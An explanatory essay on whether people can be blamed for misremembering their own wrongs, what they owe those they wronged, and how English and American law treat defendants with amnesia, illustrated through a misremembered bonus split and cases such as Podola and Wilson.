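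## Can people be blamed for misremembering what they did?

People can be blamed for misremembering what they did, though their fault is usually trusting a memory they should have checked. If Anna tells her manager that the split was even, her colleague may well think Anna should have remembered the $700.

There is a short argument that he is mistaken:

1. People are to blame only for what they control.
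2. People don't control what they seem to remember.
3. So people are never to blame for misremembering.

Anna also seems to fail the awareness condition, because she doesn't know her memory is false. Bernecker discusses a similar argument about forgetting and doubts both its premises.

### How much control do people have over memory?

The second premise is less obvious than it looks. Anna can't decide to remember 500 in the way she can decide to type it, but people can do things that change what they later remember. Scopolamine and benzodiazepines can cause amnesia, and propranolol, taken soon after a traumatic event, can make the memory less detailed and less upsetting. People can also forget to some extent just by trying.

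In a typical experiment on "directed forgetting", participants study a list of words. The experimenter then tells some of them to forget it and the others to remember it. Everyone studies a second list and then tries to recall the words from both. Those told to forget recall fewer words from the first list, and sometimes more from the second. The usual explanation is that the instruction makes the first list temporarily harder to retrieve without erasing it.

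The effect also occurs with memories of people's own lives. Bernecker cites a 2005 experiment by Joslyn and Oakes in which participants told to forget recalled about 24% fewer personal events from the previous week than those told to remember. He also cites a difference of 11% from *Directed forgetting of recently recalled autobiographical memories* (Barnier, Conway and colleagues, 2007). This second result is about autobiographical memories, though Bernecker describes it as being about words on a list. Barnier and colleagues found the effect in all six experiments, and it was no stronger for negative memories than for positive or neutral ones.

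Barnier and colleagues suggest that people who repeatedly suppress a memory in daily life may forget it more thoroughly and for longer. If so, and if Anna thought about something else whenever the figure 700 came to mind, she might have helped cause her own forgetting. This is still speculation. The British Psychological Society, describing a 2012 experiment on intentionally forgetting autobiographical memories, lists how long the effect lasts as a question for future research. Schlichting and Bäuml (2016) also report, in *Brief wakeful resting can eliminate directed forgetting*, that a short rest can be enough to remove the effect.

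These experiments differ greatly from Anna's case. The participants were trying to forget because a researcher had told them to, and most of what they forgot was recent and harmless. They also only failed to recall things and didn't come to remember a kinder version of what they had done, so the experiments show some control over forgetting but don't show that people can control misremembering. And Barnier and colleagues found that the forgotten memories came back when the researchers cued them directly. If Anna had merely suppressed the figure, her colleague's complaint that "You only paid me $300" might bring it back, since it is about as direct a cue as she could get.

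Trakas has a better argument against the second premise, one that doesn't depend on laboratory effects. She considers the view that people can influence their memories only in advance. A student, for example, can study carefully and still go blank in the exam, when it is too late to do anything about it. On this view, Anna could have tried to memorize the figure five years ago, but she can do nothing about what comes to mind now.

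Trakas replies that remembering often takes time, and that people can act while they are doing it. Whether a memory comes to mind unbidden or only after a deliberate search, a person can compare it with her other memories, ask what she might be leaving out, and consider whether her interests or prejudices have distorted it. She can also ask someone else. Trakas doesn't think people must do this every time they remember something, which would be exhausting and mostly pointless. She also accepts that brain disorders and difficult circumstances can prevent people from doing it.

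Checking a memory by thinking harder can reinforce an error, though. Anna would compare the even split with her other beliefs, including her belief that she normally splits things evenly, and might become more confident in her mistake. Looking up the payment would be a much better check.

Even that wouldn't give her control over what she seems to remember. After reading the bank statement, she might still picture herself typing 500. But she can control whether she believes the picture and repeats it to her manager. The second premise may therefore be true of the memory itself, but it is false of Anna's believing and repeating it.

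### Tracing the error to an earlier choice

Even if blame requires control, we might be able to trace Anna's false memory to an earlier choice. The philosopher Holly Smith calls such a choice a "benighting act", in which a person damages her knowledge, or fails to improve it, and so later does wrong without realising it.

Bernecker illustrates tracing with two people who forget their partners' birthdays. One has never done so before and the other does it often. The second is more to blame, because he could have known that he forgets birthdays and set a reminder.

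Anna's case could be similar. Suppose that a year after the split, she told a friend that she and her colleague had shared the bonus equally, knowing this was false. She told the story a few more times, and now she remembers it that way. We could trace her false memory to lies she told with full control and awareness. But she may not have known that telling the story would change her memory. If people are to blame only for results they could reasonably have foreseen, she is to blame for the lies but perhaps not for the memory.

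Bernecker's main objection is that some blame for forgetting cannot be traced to an earlier choice. He describes Jill, who goes to collect her son from school and leaves her baby asleep in the car on a hot day. This normally takes a few minutes, but she gets into a dispute at the school that lasts for hours, and she forgets the baby, who collapses from the heat. We could blame Jill for not setting an alarm, but that would be blaming her for relying on her memory, not for forgetting. To trace blame for the forgetting itself to an earlier choice, we would have to suppose that she had reason to think her memory was unusually bad. If it had never failed her on anything important, she had no such reason, yet many people would still blame her for forgetting.

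The distinction matters less to Anna's colleague. He can just as fairly complain that she should have checked as that she should have remembered, and checking is something she could actually have done.

Bernecker also considers relaxing the awareness condition, so that Anna could be to blame if a rational person in her situation would have been aware of the truth. He rejects this because nobody can say with any precision how much a rational person would remember. Rational people forget things too, and it is hard to know whether one would still remember the $700 after five years. It is much easier to say what a rational person would do if a colleague disputed the figure and the record was in her inbox.

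### What the error expresses

Attributionists reject the first premise of the argument. They think Anna's blame depends on whether her false memory expresses her attitude to her colleague. A man who forgets his partner's birthday because he doesn't much care about her is to blame for forgetting, even though he didn't choose to. Similarly, Anna may have forgotten the $700 because her colleague's loss never mattered much to her, or remembered an even split because she cares more about seeming fair than about what happened to him.

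The philosopher George Sher applies this approach to Alessandra, who forgets her dog in a hot car. He thinks she is to blame because she fell below the standard of care an owner owes her pet, and because her lapse reflects something about her, such as her anxiety about her children. Bernecker objects that Alessandra might love her dog dearly and have looked after it perfectly until that day. To blame her, an attributionist has to find a flaw that explains the lapse, and may misjudge her character in order to find one.

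Anna's colleague would run the same risk. If her error came from a wish to look good, it may express something objectionable. If she was guessing from habit, the error reflects years of splitting things evenly, which is to her credit.

Anna's colleague could learn something from how she reacts to the bank statement. Bernecker suggests that forgetting a partner's birthday expresses disregard if the person doesn't care much about the partner and won't admit fault or apologise when he finds out. If Anna is horrified and offers to put things right, her colleague has less reason to read indifference into her memory. If she shrugs, he has more reason to, though her reaction is better evidence of her attitude now than of what caused the error. An attributionist may also be able to blame her for the shrug.

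### Responsibility that comes from something else

Retkoceri argues that any responsibility people have to make sure their memories are true comes from a responsibility for something else.

In Retkoceri's example, a mountain climber remembers seeing three small rocks arranged in a triangle on a summit when he was fourteen. It makes no moral difference if there were really four rocks in a rectangle. If people were responsible for the truth of their memories as such, they would be responsible for this one and every other. Nobody could check them all, and a duty that nobody can fulfil would be odd. If the rocks turned out to be a clue in a murder case, Retkoceri argues, the responsibility would come from the need to help solve the murder.

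Sometimes remembering accurately is the only way to do what you ought to do. If you promise a dying friend to remember the man he was, you can keep the promise only by remembering him correctly. More often there are alternatives. If you promise to meet your wife at a restaurant at nine on Sunday, you can remember the arrangement or write it down. You become responsible for remembering it correctly if you choose to rely on your memory, or if remembering is the better way to keep the promise.

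By this reasoning, Anna has no responsibility to get the split right while she is idly thinking about the old project, at least if nothing depends on it. But when her manager asks about the split, she has a responsibility not to mislead him in a way that hurts her colleague. She can meet that responsibility by checking the record or saying she isn't sure. If she relies on her memory instead, she becomes responsible for whether that memory is accurate.

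Retkoceri adds that Anna must have some reason to doubt her memory, or at least that she should be aware of one. The reason could be specific, such as also remembering her colleague complaining that he could barely cover his rent out of $300, which wouldn't fit with her having sent him $500. It could also be general, such as knowing that she often mixes up figures or that human memory is unreliable.

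Everyone has that last reason, but on Retkoceri's view it doesn't require constant checking, because whether you should check depends on how the stakes compare with the effort. If you are fairly sure that your wife asked for mango juice, you needn't drive home to make sure, unless perhaps she has a serious allergy. But suppose a doctor has to choose between two drugs and knows that her patient is highly allergic to one of them. She is confident that she remembers which, and looking at the patient's file would take a second. She ought to look, even though nothing about this particular memory seems wrong.

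Anna's case falls between the juice and the drugs. Nobody will die if she is wrong about $200, but she could find the payment record in a minute, and her colleague's reputation may depend on her answer. His complaint also gives her a specific reason to doubt her memory. Even if she thinks he is the one who has misremembered, that is no reason not to look, because the record would show which of them is right.

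### What a self-serving motive adds

Would Anna be more to blame if her error came from a wish to look fair rather than from tiredness? Her colleague would probably resent it more. But if she didn't know the wish was influencing her, she would have had no more control over it than over being tired.

Philosophers have argued about this most in connection with self-deception. Nelkin (2012), in *Responsibility and Self-Deception*, divides them into two main camps. Intentionalists think that self-deceivers deceive themselves on purpose and believe the truth at some level. If so, it is easy to see how they can be blamed, since they choose to do it. Motivationists think that a desire or emotion leads people to a belief without their intending to deceive themselves, and perhaps without their knowing it. That makes blame harder to justify. The philosopher Galeotti (not the economist who studied cheating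 with Saucet and Villeval) notes in *The Attribution of Responsibility to Self-Deceivers* that on every account, the self-deceiver lacks direct, conscious control over how she forms the belief.

Nelkin, a motivationist, holds that a person deceives herself when she wants to believe something, this desire biases how she treats the evidence, and she comes to believe it even though the evidence available to her points the other way. A more general desire isn't enough. Nelkin's example is Otis, who wants to have an answer to every question. When asked whether the 1991 Braves would have beaten the 1999 Yankees, he looks only at the statistics that let him form an opinion, which on Nelkin's account makes him biased but not self-deceived.

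Anna may not be deceiving herself either. To do that, she would have to want to believe that she split this bonus evenly, and a vague wish to feel good about herself might not count. The evidence available to her would also have to suggest that she didn't split it evenly. It probably does if she has the payment record in her inbox, but it may not if she has only a vivid memory and her usual habits to go on.

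Even if Anna has deceived herself, she might not be to blame. DeWeese-Boyd's *Taking Care* (2007) sets out Neil Levy's argument that motivationists should rarely blame self-deceivers. Levy thinks a person is to blame for self-deception only if she recognises that the matter is important and has some doubt about what she believes. If she has no doubt, she has no reason to take special care. Someone who has successfully deceived herself no longer has any doubt, so she is to blame only if she had doubts earlier and suppressed them.

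The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford described a person who meets both conditions. A shipowner suspects that his old ship is unsafe and knows that repairs would be expensive. He talks himself out of his worries, sends the ship off full of emigrants, and collects the insurance when it sinks. On Levy's account, the shipowner can be blamed because he had doubts and suppressed them. But Levy's account can't blame DeWeese-Boyd's example, Alberta, who chooses a factory to make her company's clothes. Because one factory is by far the cheapest, it never occurs to her that it might use slave labour, although she could easily find evidence that it does.

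DeWeese-Boyd thinks that a lack of doubt needn't excuse people, because failing to doubt can itself be careless. He uses John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account, on which, roughly, people have the control needed for responsibility if they could recognise good reasons to act differently in a range of situations and would act on such a reason in at least one. DeWeese-Boyd argues that self-deceivers can generally resist their biases in this sense, even when they have no specific doubt. How much they are to blame then depends on how serious the resulting wrong is and how much effort it would have taken to avoid the self-deception.

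We can test whether Anna has this kind of control by reversing who benefits. Suppose someone told her that she had kept only $300 and that her colleague owed her $200. If she would open her inbox at once, she is able to check her memory when she has a reason to, so inability doesn't explain why she fails to check when he says that she owes him $200.

So an unconscious wish can be more like a bias at one time and more like a choice at another. If it helped shape Anna's memory years ago, she didn't choose that and probably couldn't have noticed it. But once her colleague has objected, she can choose whether to check her memory. If she avoids checking because she likes the version she remembers, her motive makes the failure worse than if she had been busy. It is still not as bad as the shipowner's, because he suspected the truth and talked himself out of it, which she never did.

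### Duties to remember one's own wrongs

None of this requires Anna to have a duty to remember the split. But some philosophers, such as Jeffrey Blustein, whom Retkoceri cites, have asked whether and when people have a duty to remember. Reiheld's (2010) dissertation, *Rightly or for Ill*, proposes seven rules for individual memory, all of which allow exceptions. The sixth, which would cover Anna, is that people ought to remember their own wrongs to avoid causing further harm.

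One of Reiheld's examples is Katie, who holds a grudge against her brother for telling on her when they were young, which made her miss a family trip to Europe. Because she has forgotten that he told on her for punching a hole in his door and smashing his bike, she blames him far too much. Anna could make the same mistake by deciding that her colleague is greedy for asking about money she thinks she paid him.

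A real example is Lewis "Scooter" Libby, chief of staff to Vice President Dick Cheney. In 2007, a jury convicted him of lying and obstructing justice during an investigation into who had revealed that Valerie Plame worked secretly for the CIA. Libby's defence was that he had forgotten both that he knew about Plame and whom he had told. Reiheld assumes for the sake of argument that this was true, and still thinks he was to blame. Her seventh rule is that people who know they have a bad memory should avoid situations where it will do harm or make up for it, for instance by keeping records. She thinks Libby should have recorded what he had done, even though prosecutors could have used the record against him.

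The philosopher Christopher Zurn objected to an early version of this argument. He said that if an electronic organiser reminds you of a friend's birthday, you haven't fulfilled your duty to remember it and have only prevented the harm of forgetting. Reiheld replies that preventing harm is the point, and that people who set themselves reminders are still taking responsibility for remembering, just as parents who hire a babysitter are still looking after their children. On this view, Anna doesn't have to remember the figure 700 for five years if she keeps the payment record and checks it when it matters.

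Reiheld says remembering one's own wrongs is desirable in itself, but her reasons are that people who forget their wrongs may repeat them and can't do anything to reduce the harm. These look like the derived responsibilities Retkoceri describes. If Anna had repaid the $200 long ago and would never do such a thing again, it is hard to see what harm she would do by forgetting what she did. Someone could argue that she still owes it to her colleague to remember, but they would need a reason other than preventing harm.

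A duty to remember also isn't much help to someone whose memory has already gone wrong, because she can't tell that she is violating it. It would have been more useful on the afternoon of the split, when Anna knew what she had done and could have made sure she would remember it or, better, corrected the payment. Doing neither could be the earlier choice that tracing requires, if she could have foreseen that she might forget.

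But few people keep records of their petty wrongs, and Reiheld doesn't want to demand moral perfection. She judges most harshly those who make a habit of blameworthy remembering or forgetting, or who encourage it in others. She excuses people who can neither remember nor compensate for forgetting. Unlike Anna, the patient known as H.M., who couldn't form new memories of facts and events after brain surgery, might never have been able to learn to rely on records.

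### When is Anna to blame?

Suppose first that Anna is reminiscing with a friend who has never met her colleague, and says in passing that she always split bonuses evenly. This is false, but nobody has contradicted her and nothing depends on what she says. Unless she caused the error herself, she isn't to blame for it, even though it flatters her.

Now suppose her colleague tells her he received only $300. When their manager asks about it, Anna says "we split it evenly" without opening her inbox. She is to blame for that answer, because she had reason to doubt her memory, she could easily have checked it, and her mistake harmed her colleague. He can fairly accuse her of being careless with his reputation. She would be more to blame if she had already been wrong about two other bonuses, both times in her own favour.

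When more is at stake, she may need less warning before she ought to check her memory. If the firm were about to dismiss her colleague on her word alone, she ought to look up the payment even if nobody had questioned her memory, just as the doctor ought to look at the file.

It also doesn't help her if her memory happens to be right. Suppose she had split the money evenly, and her colleague was the one who misremembered. If she answered without checking, she was just as careless, although she did him no injustice. Retkoceri makes a similar point about the restaurant. A husband who thinks the date is on Monday, but happens to eat there on Sunday at nine, hasn't really kept his promise.

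Finally, suppose that the payment record no longer exists. Anna may not remember the $700 however hard she tries, but she can still tell her manager that she remembers an even split, that her colleague remembers getting $300, and that she could be wrong. If she says this, and did nothing earlier to cause the error, she isn't to blame for misremembering. But if she insists that her colleague must be mistaken, she is to blame for claiming more certainty than she has a right to.

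## What do wrongdoers who misremember owe the people they wronged?

Wrongdoers who misremember owe their victims nearly everything that other wrongdoers do, but they often can't give it until someone persuades them of what they did. Anna's financial debt is simple, because she still has $200 that should have gone to her colleague, and her false memory doesn't make it hers. An apology, remorse and an explanation are harder, because each depends on what she knows.

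### Apology, answerability and remorse without the memory

Suppose Anna has now read the bank statement. She believes that she kept $700, although she still pictures herself typing 500.

To apologise for the split, Anna needs to know what she did, whom it hurt and why it was wrong. She can learn the first two from the statement and her colleague, and she can work out the third, since she had no special claim to more than half. *Blameworthiness Without Culpability*, a philosophy paper about accidents and apologies, holds that an apology lets a guilty person belatedly show her victim the respect he deserves. Anna can do that without remembering the afternoon, as long as she accepts that she took more than her share. Saying "I'm sorry if I short-changed you" would not be enough, because her colleague wants her to admit that she did.

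Anna may owe her colleague a second apology. Suppose she told her manager that the split was even, and nobody had yet given her a reason to doubt it. She wasn't to blame for saying so, but she made her colleague look greedy. The same paper argues that people who cause harm by accident should often apologise too, and that they would seem callous if they felt no special regret about their part in it. The philosopher Bernard Williams called this feeling "agent-regret". Anna can tell her colleague that she believed her answer when she gave it and is sorry for how it made him look. She should also correct her answer with the manager.

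Answerability involves two demands, and Anna can meet only one of them. She can respond to a demand for justification, because the figures show her that she had none for the split. But she can't explain why she did it, because she has no evidence of her reasons, and she might confabulate one without noticing. According to *Blameworthiness Without Culpability*, people who can't justify or explain what they did should be ready to admit it. So "I don't know why I did it, and I can't think of a good reason" is a proper answer, even if her colleague finds it frustrating. McDougal treats the same inability to explain as a ground for mercy.

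A wrongdoer who doesn't remember what she did may be unable to feel remorse, at least at first. *Amnesia and remorse*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, discusses Maciej Zientarski, who drove cars on a Polish television programme. In February 2008, he was test-driving a Ferrari at about 140 to 150 km/h in a 50 km/h zone when he hit a bridge pillar. His passenger, a friend, died. Zientarski spent a month in a coma and lost all memory of the two years before the crash. At his trial, the prosecutor argued that his lack of remorse should count against him in sentencing. He was sentenced to three years in prison.

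Zientarski agreed that he felt no remorse. He said he wanted to, but that it was as if someone had told him the plot of a film and then added that he was the villain. He tried to make himself feel something by hanging pictures on his bedroom wall of the car before and after the crash, and of his friend's grave. The post suggests that when a person has lost this much memory, being troubled by his lack of remorse may be the most we can hope for, and may be enough.

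One reader, commenting on the post, goes further and argues that remorse may not make sense unless a person can remember the act, or at least imagine it, from the inside. Suppose the police tell you that three years ago, in a restaurant, you absent-mindedly left the top of a salt shaker unscrewed. Another customer got a plateful of salt and died, because he had a heart condition nobody knew about. You remember none of this, so it seems appropriate for you to feel sadness but not remorse.

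The example doesn't isolate the effect of memory, though, because you also did nothing seriously wrong. If a video showed you loosening the top as a prank, remorse would make sense even if you had forgotten it. Memory probably makes remorse easier to feel without being necessary for it.

Remorse also involves more than a feeling. According to the post, we usually hope that wrongdoers will feel horror at what they did, resolve not to do it again, and want to apologise and make amends. As soon as Anna believes the statement, she can do all of this except feel the horror. If the horror never comes, her colleague shouldn't conclude that she doesn't care, which is what the prosecutor seems to have concluded about Zientarski.

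### Blame as a dialogue

Without the bank statement, Anna and her colleague may not get as far as an apology. The philosopher Michael McKenna models moral responsibility on conversation. *Blameworthiness Without Culpability* develops this idea, and says that when we blame someone, we typically tell her that she did something, that it was wrong, and what she should do about it now. It adds that blame often opens a dialogue, and so is not yet a final verdict. *What Is an Excuse* (2018) similarly counts calling for an explanation or an apology as a way of blaming someone.

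Suppose the colleague says, "You kept $700 of our bonus. That was unfair, and you should apologise." Anna could argue that it was fair, offer an excuse or apologise, but in each case she would be admitting that she kept the $700. Her false memory leads her to deny this, so they never discuss whether it was unfair. He wants an apology, she wants him to withdraw the accusation, and both are sincere.

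A liar would also stall the conversation, but she would know what she ought to say and might say it if she felt guilty enough. Anna thinks she has done nothing wrong, so her conscience won't prompt her to say it.

Her colleague could also read too much into her refusal to apologise. *Blameworthiness Without Culpability* argues that failing to apologise can make a person more blameworthy for the original act, because it suggests that she was never willing to justify herself to the people she affected. The paper allows exceptions, such as autistic people who miss a social cue. A person who sincerely believes she did nothing wrong should be another exception, at least if she would apologise as soon as she learned the truth.

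The paper also points out that couples can move on from a quarrel without agreeing on who was at fault, as long as someone accepts responsibility for what happened. This is less useful to Anna and her colleague, because they disagree about what happened. If she accepted responsibility for an even split, she would not be accepting responsibility for anything he complains about.

### When the victim may be mistaken too

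Getting the figure right may not be enough for the colleague. In *Ethics and Memory*, Trakas reports the philosopher Sue Campbell's view that a memory must have both accuracy and integrity to be faithful to the past. Integrity means appreciating the emotional and social significance of what happened, including how it affected other people. If Anna accepts that she kept $700 but thinks of it as a bit of old office paperwork, her belief is accurate but lacks integrity.

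Trakas argues that integrity also makes memory more accurate, because people get a more complete picture of a shared event by combining several perspectives on it. Anna's colleague can tell her that he had trusted her to be fair and was too embarrassed to complain, which she could not have learned from a bank statement.

But victims can misremember too, as Stillwell and Baumeister's retelling experiment suggests. Suppose the colleague remembers getting only $100, and remembers Anna laughing about it. The statement shows that he got $300. She should apologise for leaving him $200 short, not $400, and she can correct the figure without dismissing everything else he remembers. No record shows whether she laughed, so she can say that she doesn't remember laughing, and that it would have been cruel if she had.

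If there are no records, Anna has a harder choice. Trakas recommends self-criticism and openness to other people's perspectives as virtues of memory. These virtues give her reason to take her colleague's account seriously, but not simply to adopt it, since he would gain $200 if she did. If she thinks each of them is equally likely to be right, her expected debt is $100. Paying him that could be a sensible compromise, even though it is the wrong amount whichever of them is right.

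Apologising for keeping $700 would be different, because she would be confessing to something she only half believes. With $200 at stake, a false confession might do little harm. But if he had accused her of assault, a false confession could be disastrous, and she should say only that she doesn't remember an assault and can't be certain.

### Forgetting and forgiving

Anna's colleague might eventually stop minding because he has forgotten the split. On the standard account described in L'Hote's *Memory and the Scope of Personal Forgiveness*, he would not have forgiven her, because forgiving someone means letting go of anger while still recognising that they did wrong. Forgetting removes both the anger and the recognition. If forgetting were forgiving, a total amnesiac would forgive everyone for everything, and a victim would forgive a blow to the head that was hard enough to make him forget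 it, but not a gentler one.

So if the colleague also came to remember an even split, Anna would still owe him $200, even though nobody would be angry or have forgiven her.

Forgiveness doesn't seem to require a perfect memory, though. L'Hote imagines Martin, whose father abused him as a child. Martin remembers his father yelling at him and shoving him, has forgotten that his father locked him in a closet, and falsely remembers that his father killed his pet frog. He can't forgive his father for killing the frog, because that never happened. If forgiveness required perfect memory, people could hardly forgive anything. But if it were enough to know that someone had wronged him somehow, Martin could forgive abuse that he would never knowingly have forgiven. L'Hote thinks forgiveness requires something in between, but doesn't settle how much memory is enough.

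Forgetting some of the details may even help a victim forgive. Caravà and McCarroll argue in *Forgiving Unbound* that a victim has to remember that the other person did wrong but can forget the emotional details, which makes the memory less likely to bring back the anger. They cite evidence that people with anxiety disorders forget the emotional details of bad events less than healthy people do, and that their negative emotions last longer. That evidence is about distress rather than forgiveness, so it supports their view only indirectly.

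Jones and Tierney (2023), in *Forgetting to Un-Forgive*, argue that victims can also undo forgiveness by forgetting. In their example, Olivia makes cruel comments on a draft by Emma, a fellow student. Olivia apologises and Emma forgives her, but Emma keeps brooding on the comments until she can't work. Resenting Olivia again wouldn't help, so Emma tries to forget the comments. She might take up meditation, delete the draft and ask Olivia never to mention it. If this works, Emma will no longer recognise that Olivia wronged her, so by the standard account she will no longer forgive her. Jones and Tierney count this as un-forgiving only if Emma forgets in order to undo her forgiveness.

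One problem for Jones and Tierney's account is that a person might need to know about a wrong to forgive it, but not need to remember it afterward. If a lender cancels a debt and later forgets the loan, the debt is still cancelled. They allow that their account could instead describe letting go of forgiveness. They also rely on the directed forgetting experiments, in which a direct cue brought the memories back.

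Whatever we call it, Emma's choice affects what Olivia owes her. Olivia may want to talk about what she did, but Jones and Tierney think she should keep quiet for Emma's sake. Similarly, if Anna's colleague had forgiven her and then worked hard to put the split out of his mind, a belated apology might do more for Anna than for him.

### Continuing failures to put things right

Suppose instead that the wrongdoer does nothing for decades. Douglas (2019), in *Punishing Wrongs from the Distant Past*, starts from a view like Khoury and Matheson's, on which culpability fades as psychological connections weaken. It seems to follow that a man who committed a serious wrong at 20 may deserve little or no punishment at 80. Douglas argues that we may still be able to punish him for failing to put it right:

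1. When he culpably commits a serious wrong, he acquires a duty to put it right, perhaps by compensating the victim, apologising or submitting to punishment.
2. Suppose this duty lasts until he is 40. If he does nothing, his failure is a second wrong.
3. He then has a duty to put the second wrong right, say until he is 60. If he does nothing again, that is a third wrong.
4. The same reasoning applies after 60, so at 80 he is culpable for his recent failures, even if he is no longer culpable for what he did at 20.

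The twenty-year periods are only examples. Douglas also limits the argument to serious wrongs for which the person has shown no significant remorse and made no significant attempt at repair. Anna's $200 is too small to qualify, but similar reasoning could apply to blame.

An obvious objection is that if the man assaulted someone, he should be punished for the assault, not for sixty years of failing to apologise. Douglas replies that the assault and the failures can be parts of one long wrong, which consists of violating someone's rights and leaving the violation unrectified.

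It is less clear how much punishment the failures justify. Stealing a phone seems worse than failing to return it the next day, so the man's culpability might shrink with each step. But he also fails repeatedly. Douglas thinks that if a well-off attacker spends five years passing up chances to compensate his victim and apologise, those failures may together be as serious as the assault.

Now suppose that at 30 the man began to believe, sincerely and through no fault of his own, that he had never hurt anyone. Douglas leaves open whether people in such cases do wrong the whole time they fail to put things right, or only when doing so comes to mind or might reasonably be expected to. Even if the man does wrong the whole time, he may not be to blame for it, because he does not meet the awareness condition.

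If blame requires awareness, the man is culpable for doing nothing in his twenties but not for doing nothing afterwards. Each new duty in Douglas's argument comes from an earlier culpable wrong, so the man may stop acquiring new duties. By 80, he may have no recent culpable failure to punish, while a man who remembered the assault all along and kept quiet would have many.

So on Douglas's account, a false memory could protect a wrongdoer from punishment, but only while he has no good reason to doubt it. If the victim had written to him when he was 35 and he had thrown the letter away unread, he would be culpable for not finding out what he had done.

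The same applies to Anna. Suppose she remembered the $700 for two years before she began to misremember it. For those two years, she knowingly kept money she should have handed over, and she is to blame for that as well as for the split. For the next three years, she still owed the $200, but she wasn't to blame for not paying it if she had no reason to doubt her memory. Once her colleague complains, she has one, and the longer she puts off looking for the payment record, the more she has to apologise for.

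## How does the law treat missing and false memories of a crime?

Courts in England and the United States will usually try and punish people who can't remember their crimes, provided they can understand what is happening to them. Memory can come up at four points in a criminal case, and the court asks something different at each:

1. Was the defendant guilty when he acted?
2. Is he fit to stand trial now?
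3. What sentence should he get?
4. If the sentence is death, is he fit for execution?

Guilt is a separate question from fitness for trial or execution. A defendant who is unfit for trial may well be guilty, and a prisoner who is unfit for execution is still a convicted murderer.

### Guilt at the time of the act

Guilt depends on what the defendant did and his state of mind at the time, so losing the memory afterwards isn't a defence. In a Ghanaian case reported by SuperLawGH, a man who had attacked his mother said he remembered nothing between her denying that she knew about a letter he was looking for and his learning at a police station the next day what had happened. The court held that "hysterical amnesia", meaning amnesia without a brain injury, gave him no defence and didn't support a plea of insanity.

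Memory loss can still affect whether a jury can be sure of guilt. A judgment published by PacLII, an archive of Pacific island law, discusses a man whose wife had apparently died in a fall down the stairs. He claimed amnesia, and there was little evidence of what he had done or intended. The judgment quotes a Scottish judge's view that a sane person's loss of memory, if he proves it, can help raise doubts that oblige the jury to acquit. The jury would acquit because nobody could say what happened on the stairs, not because amnesia itself made the man innocent.

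False memories cause a different problem, because they can mislead a jury. Suppose keeping the extra $200 were a crime and Anna stood trial for it. She would swear that she split the bonus evenly, and without the payment record the jury might believe her because she would be sincere. If it did, she would go free because the jury had the facts wrong, even though a false memory is not an excuse.

### Podola and fitness to stand trial

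In July 1959, a thief called Guenther Podola shot a police officer dead in the entrance to a block of flats in West London. According to *Podola Defence Rests Case* (1959), in The Press, his counsel said he had lost his memory of everything up to the day after his arrest. The prosecution said he was faking it and had "the strongest motive in the world", since a murder conviction could mean hanging.

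In the case note *R. v. Podola*, B. J. Brown (1960) writes that English defence lawyers had never relied on memory loss to stop a trial before Podola's case. Podola's counsel compared his client's mind to a railway engine that had lost a carriage and kept going. After nine days on the question, the jury decided that the amnesia wasn't genuine. They may have been right, but a reviewer in The Spectator (*Unfitness*, 1960) observed that if Podola was faking, he had chosen a condition so rare that doctors had almost no experience of it.

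A second jury convicted him, and the Home Secretary referred the case to the Court of Criminal Appeal. In *Regina v Podola*, that court held that a defendant who says he is unfit has to prove it on the balance of probabilities. It also held that even genuine amnesia would not in itself have made Podola unfit. The test, from the 1836 case *Pritchard*, includes whether the defendant can "comprehend" the proceedings well enough to make a proper defence. The court took "comprehend" to mean no more than "understand", so a defendant is fit if he can plead, knows he may object to jurors, and can follow the case. Podola was hanged that November.

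Brown thinks the court was mainly worried about encouraging fakers. The prosecution had warned that every drunk and every concussed motorist would become unfit to plead. Brown replies that few would fake amnesia, since a defendant who succeeded could be detained for life. He also objects that the court assumed defendants with amnesia are guilty. For example, the concussed motorist might have been driving recklessly because a passenger was threatening him. If the passenger ran off after the crash and the motorist can't remember him, nobody will tell the court about the threat.

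This second objection seems right to me, but it's hard to turn into a workable rule. In a Scottish case of 1907, a judge said that a defendant must be able to give his lawyers "a true history" of his life at the time of the alleged crime. Taken literally, that would make Anna unfit as well, since the history she would give is false. It would also make many ordinary defendants unfit, because people misremember many things about their own lives. Another Scottish judge later refused to take the words literally, saying this would nearly paralyse criminal justice.

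English courts still use this approach. LCCSA's *R v M* (2003), a case summary from an association of criminal solicitors, describes a man whose lawyers said his short-term memory was too poor for him to follow his trial. He thought he was fit, and a jury agreed. He lost his appeal against that finding and was sentenced to eight years in prison for sexual offences. ICLR (2016) reports a judgment that again applied the *Pritchard* test as *Podola* interpreted it. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, has proposed a modernised test. The UK government (2023) accepted most of the Commission's recommendations and said it would legislate when Parliament had time.

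### Wilson and the fairness of the trial

American courts ask more directly whether the missing memory makes the trial unfair. The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *Wilson v. United States* (1968). On an October evening in 1964, two men robbed a man at gunpoint in Washington and took his Mustang. About twenty minutes later, two men held up a pharmacy. Police chased the Mustang until it ran off the road and hit a tree. One of the men inside was dead. The other, Robert Wilson, had a fractured skull and was unconscious for three weeks. He permanently lost his memory of everything from that afternoon until he woke up, and the government accepted that he wasn't pretending.

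A trial court found Wilson incompetent and sent him to a hospital for 14 months. After a second hearing, the court found him competent because his mind was normal apart from the amnesia, and a judge then convicted him.

On appeal, Judge Skelly Wright rejected the government's argument that amnesia without a mental disorder can never make a defendant incompetent. He also rejected the opposite rule. The trial court should predict before the trial whether the defendant can get a fair one, and check afterwards whether he did. The check should cover:

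- how far the amnesia affected his ability to help his lawyer
- how far it affected his ability to testify
- how much of the evidence, including any alibi, the defence could reconstruct from other sources
- how much the government helped with the reconstruction
- how strong the prosecution's case was
- anything else that bears on fairness

If there is a substantial possibility that Wilson could have established a defence with his memory intact, the trial court should presume that he would have. It must then set aside the conviction. The government can try him again, but if it still can't make the trial fair, the court must dismiss the charges. The appeal court sent the case back for these findings.

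Judge Fahy dissented because he thought that trying Wilson was much like trying him in his absence, and that a further hearing was pointless because Wilson would be no more able to help his lawyer there. This is a good objection to the check. Judge Leventhal, who agreed with Wright's general approach, mentioned that Wilson might have testified that his dead companion forced him to take part. Only the two of them could have known whether that was true, and Wilson had forgotten, so the government could not have helped to reconstruct it. Leventhal answered that the court has to consider what is reasonable, since a defendant could always conceivably have said something that would clear him. Courts don't automatically abandon a case when a defence witness dies before the trial, though the loss is similar.

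Later courts have mostly followed the middle course. In *United States v. Swanson* (1978), the Fifth Circuit ruled that amnesia alone does not make a defendant incompetent, and said that every other court to consider the question had ruled the same way. According to *Amnesia and Competence to Stand Trial*, the Seventh Circuit listed factors much like Wright's in *United States v. Andrews* but declined to require the second check. In a more recent Fifth Circuit case, a magistrate judge found that a defendant's amnesia was real but that he was still competent.

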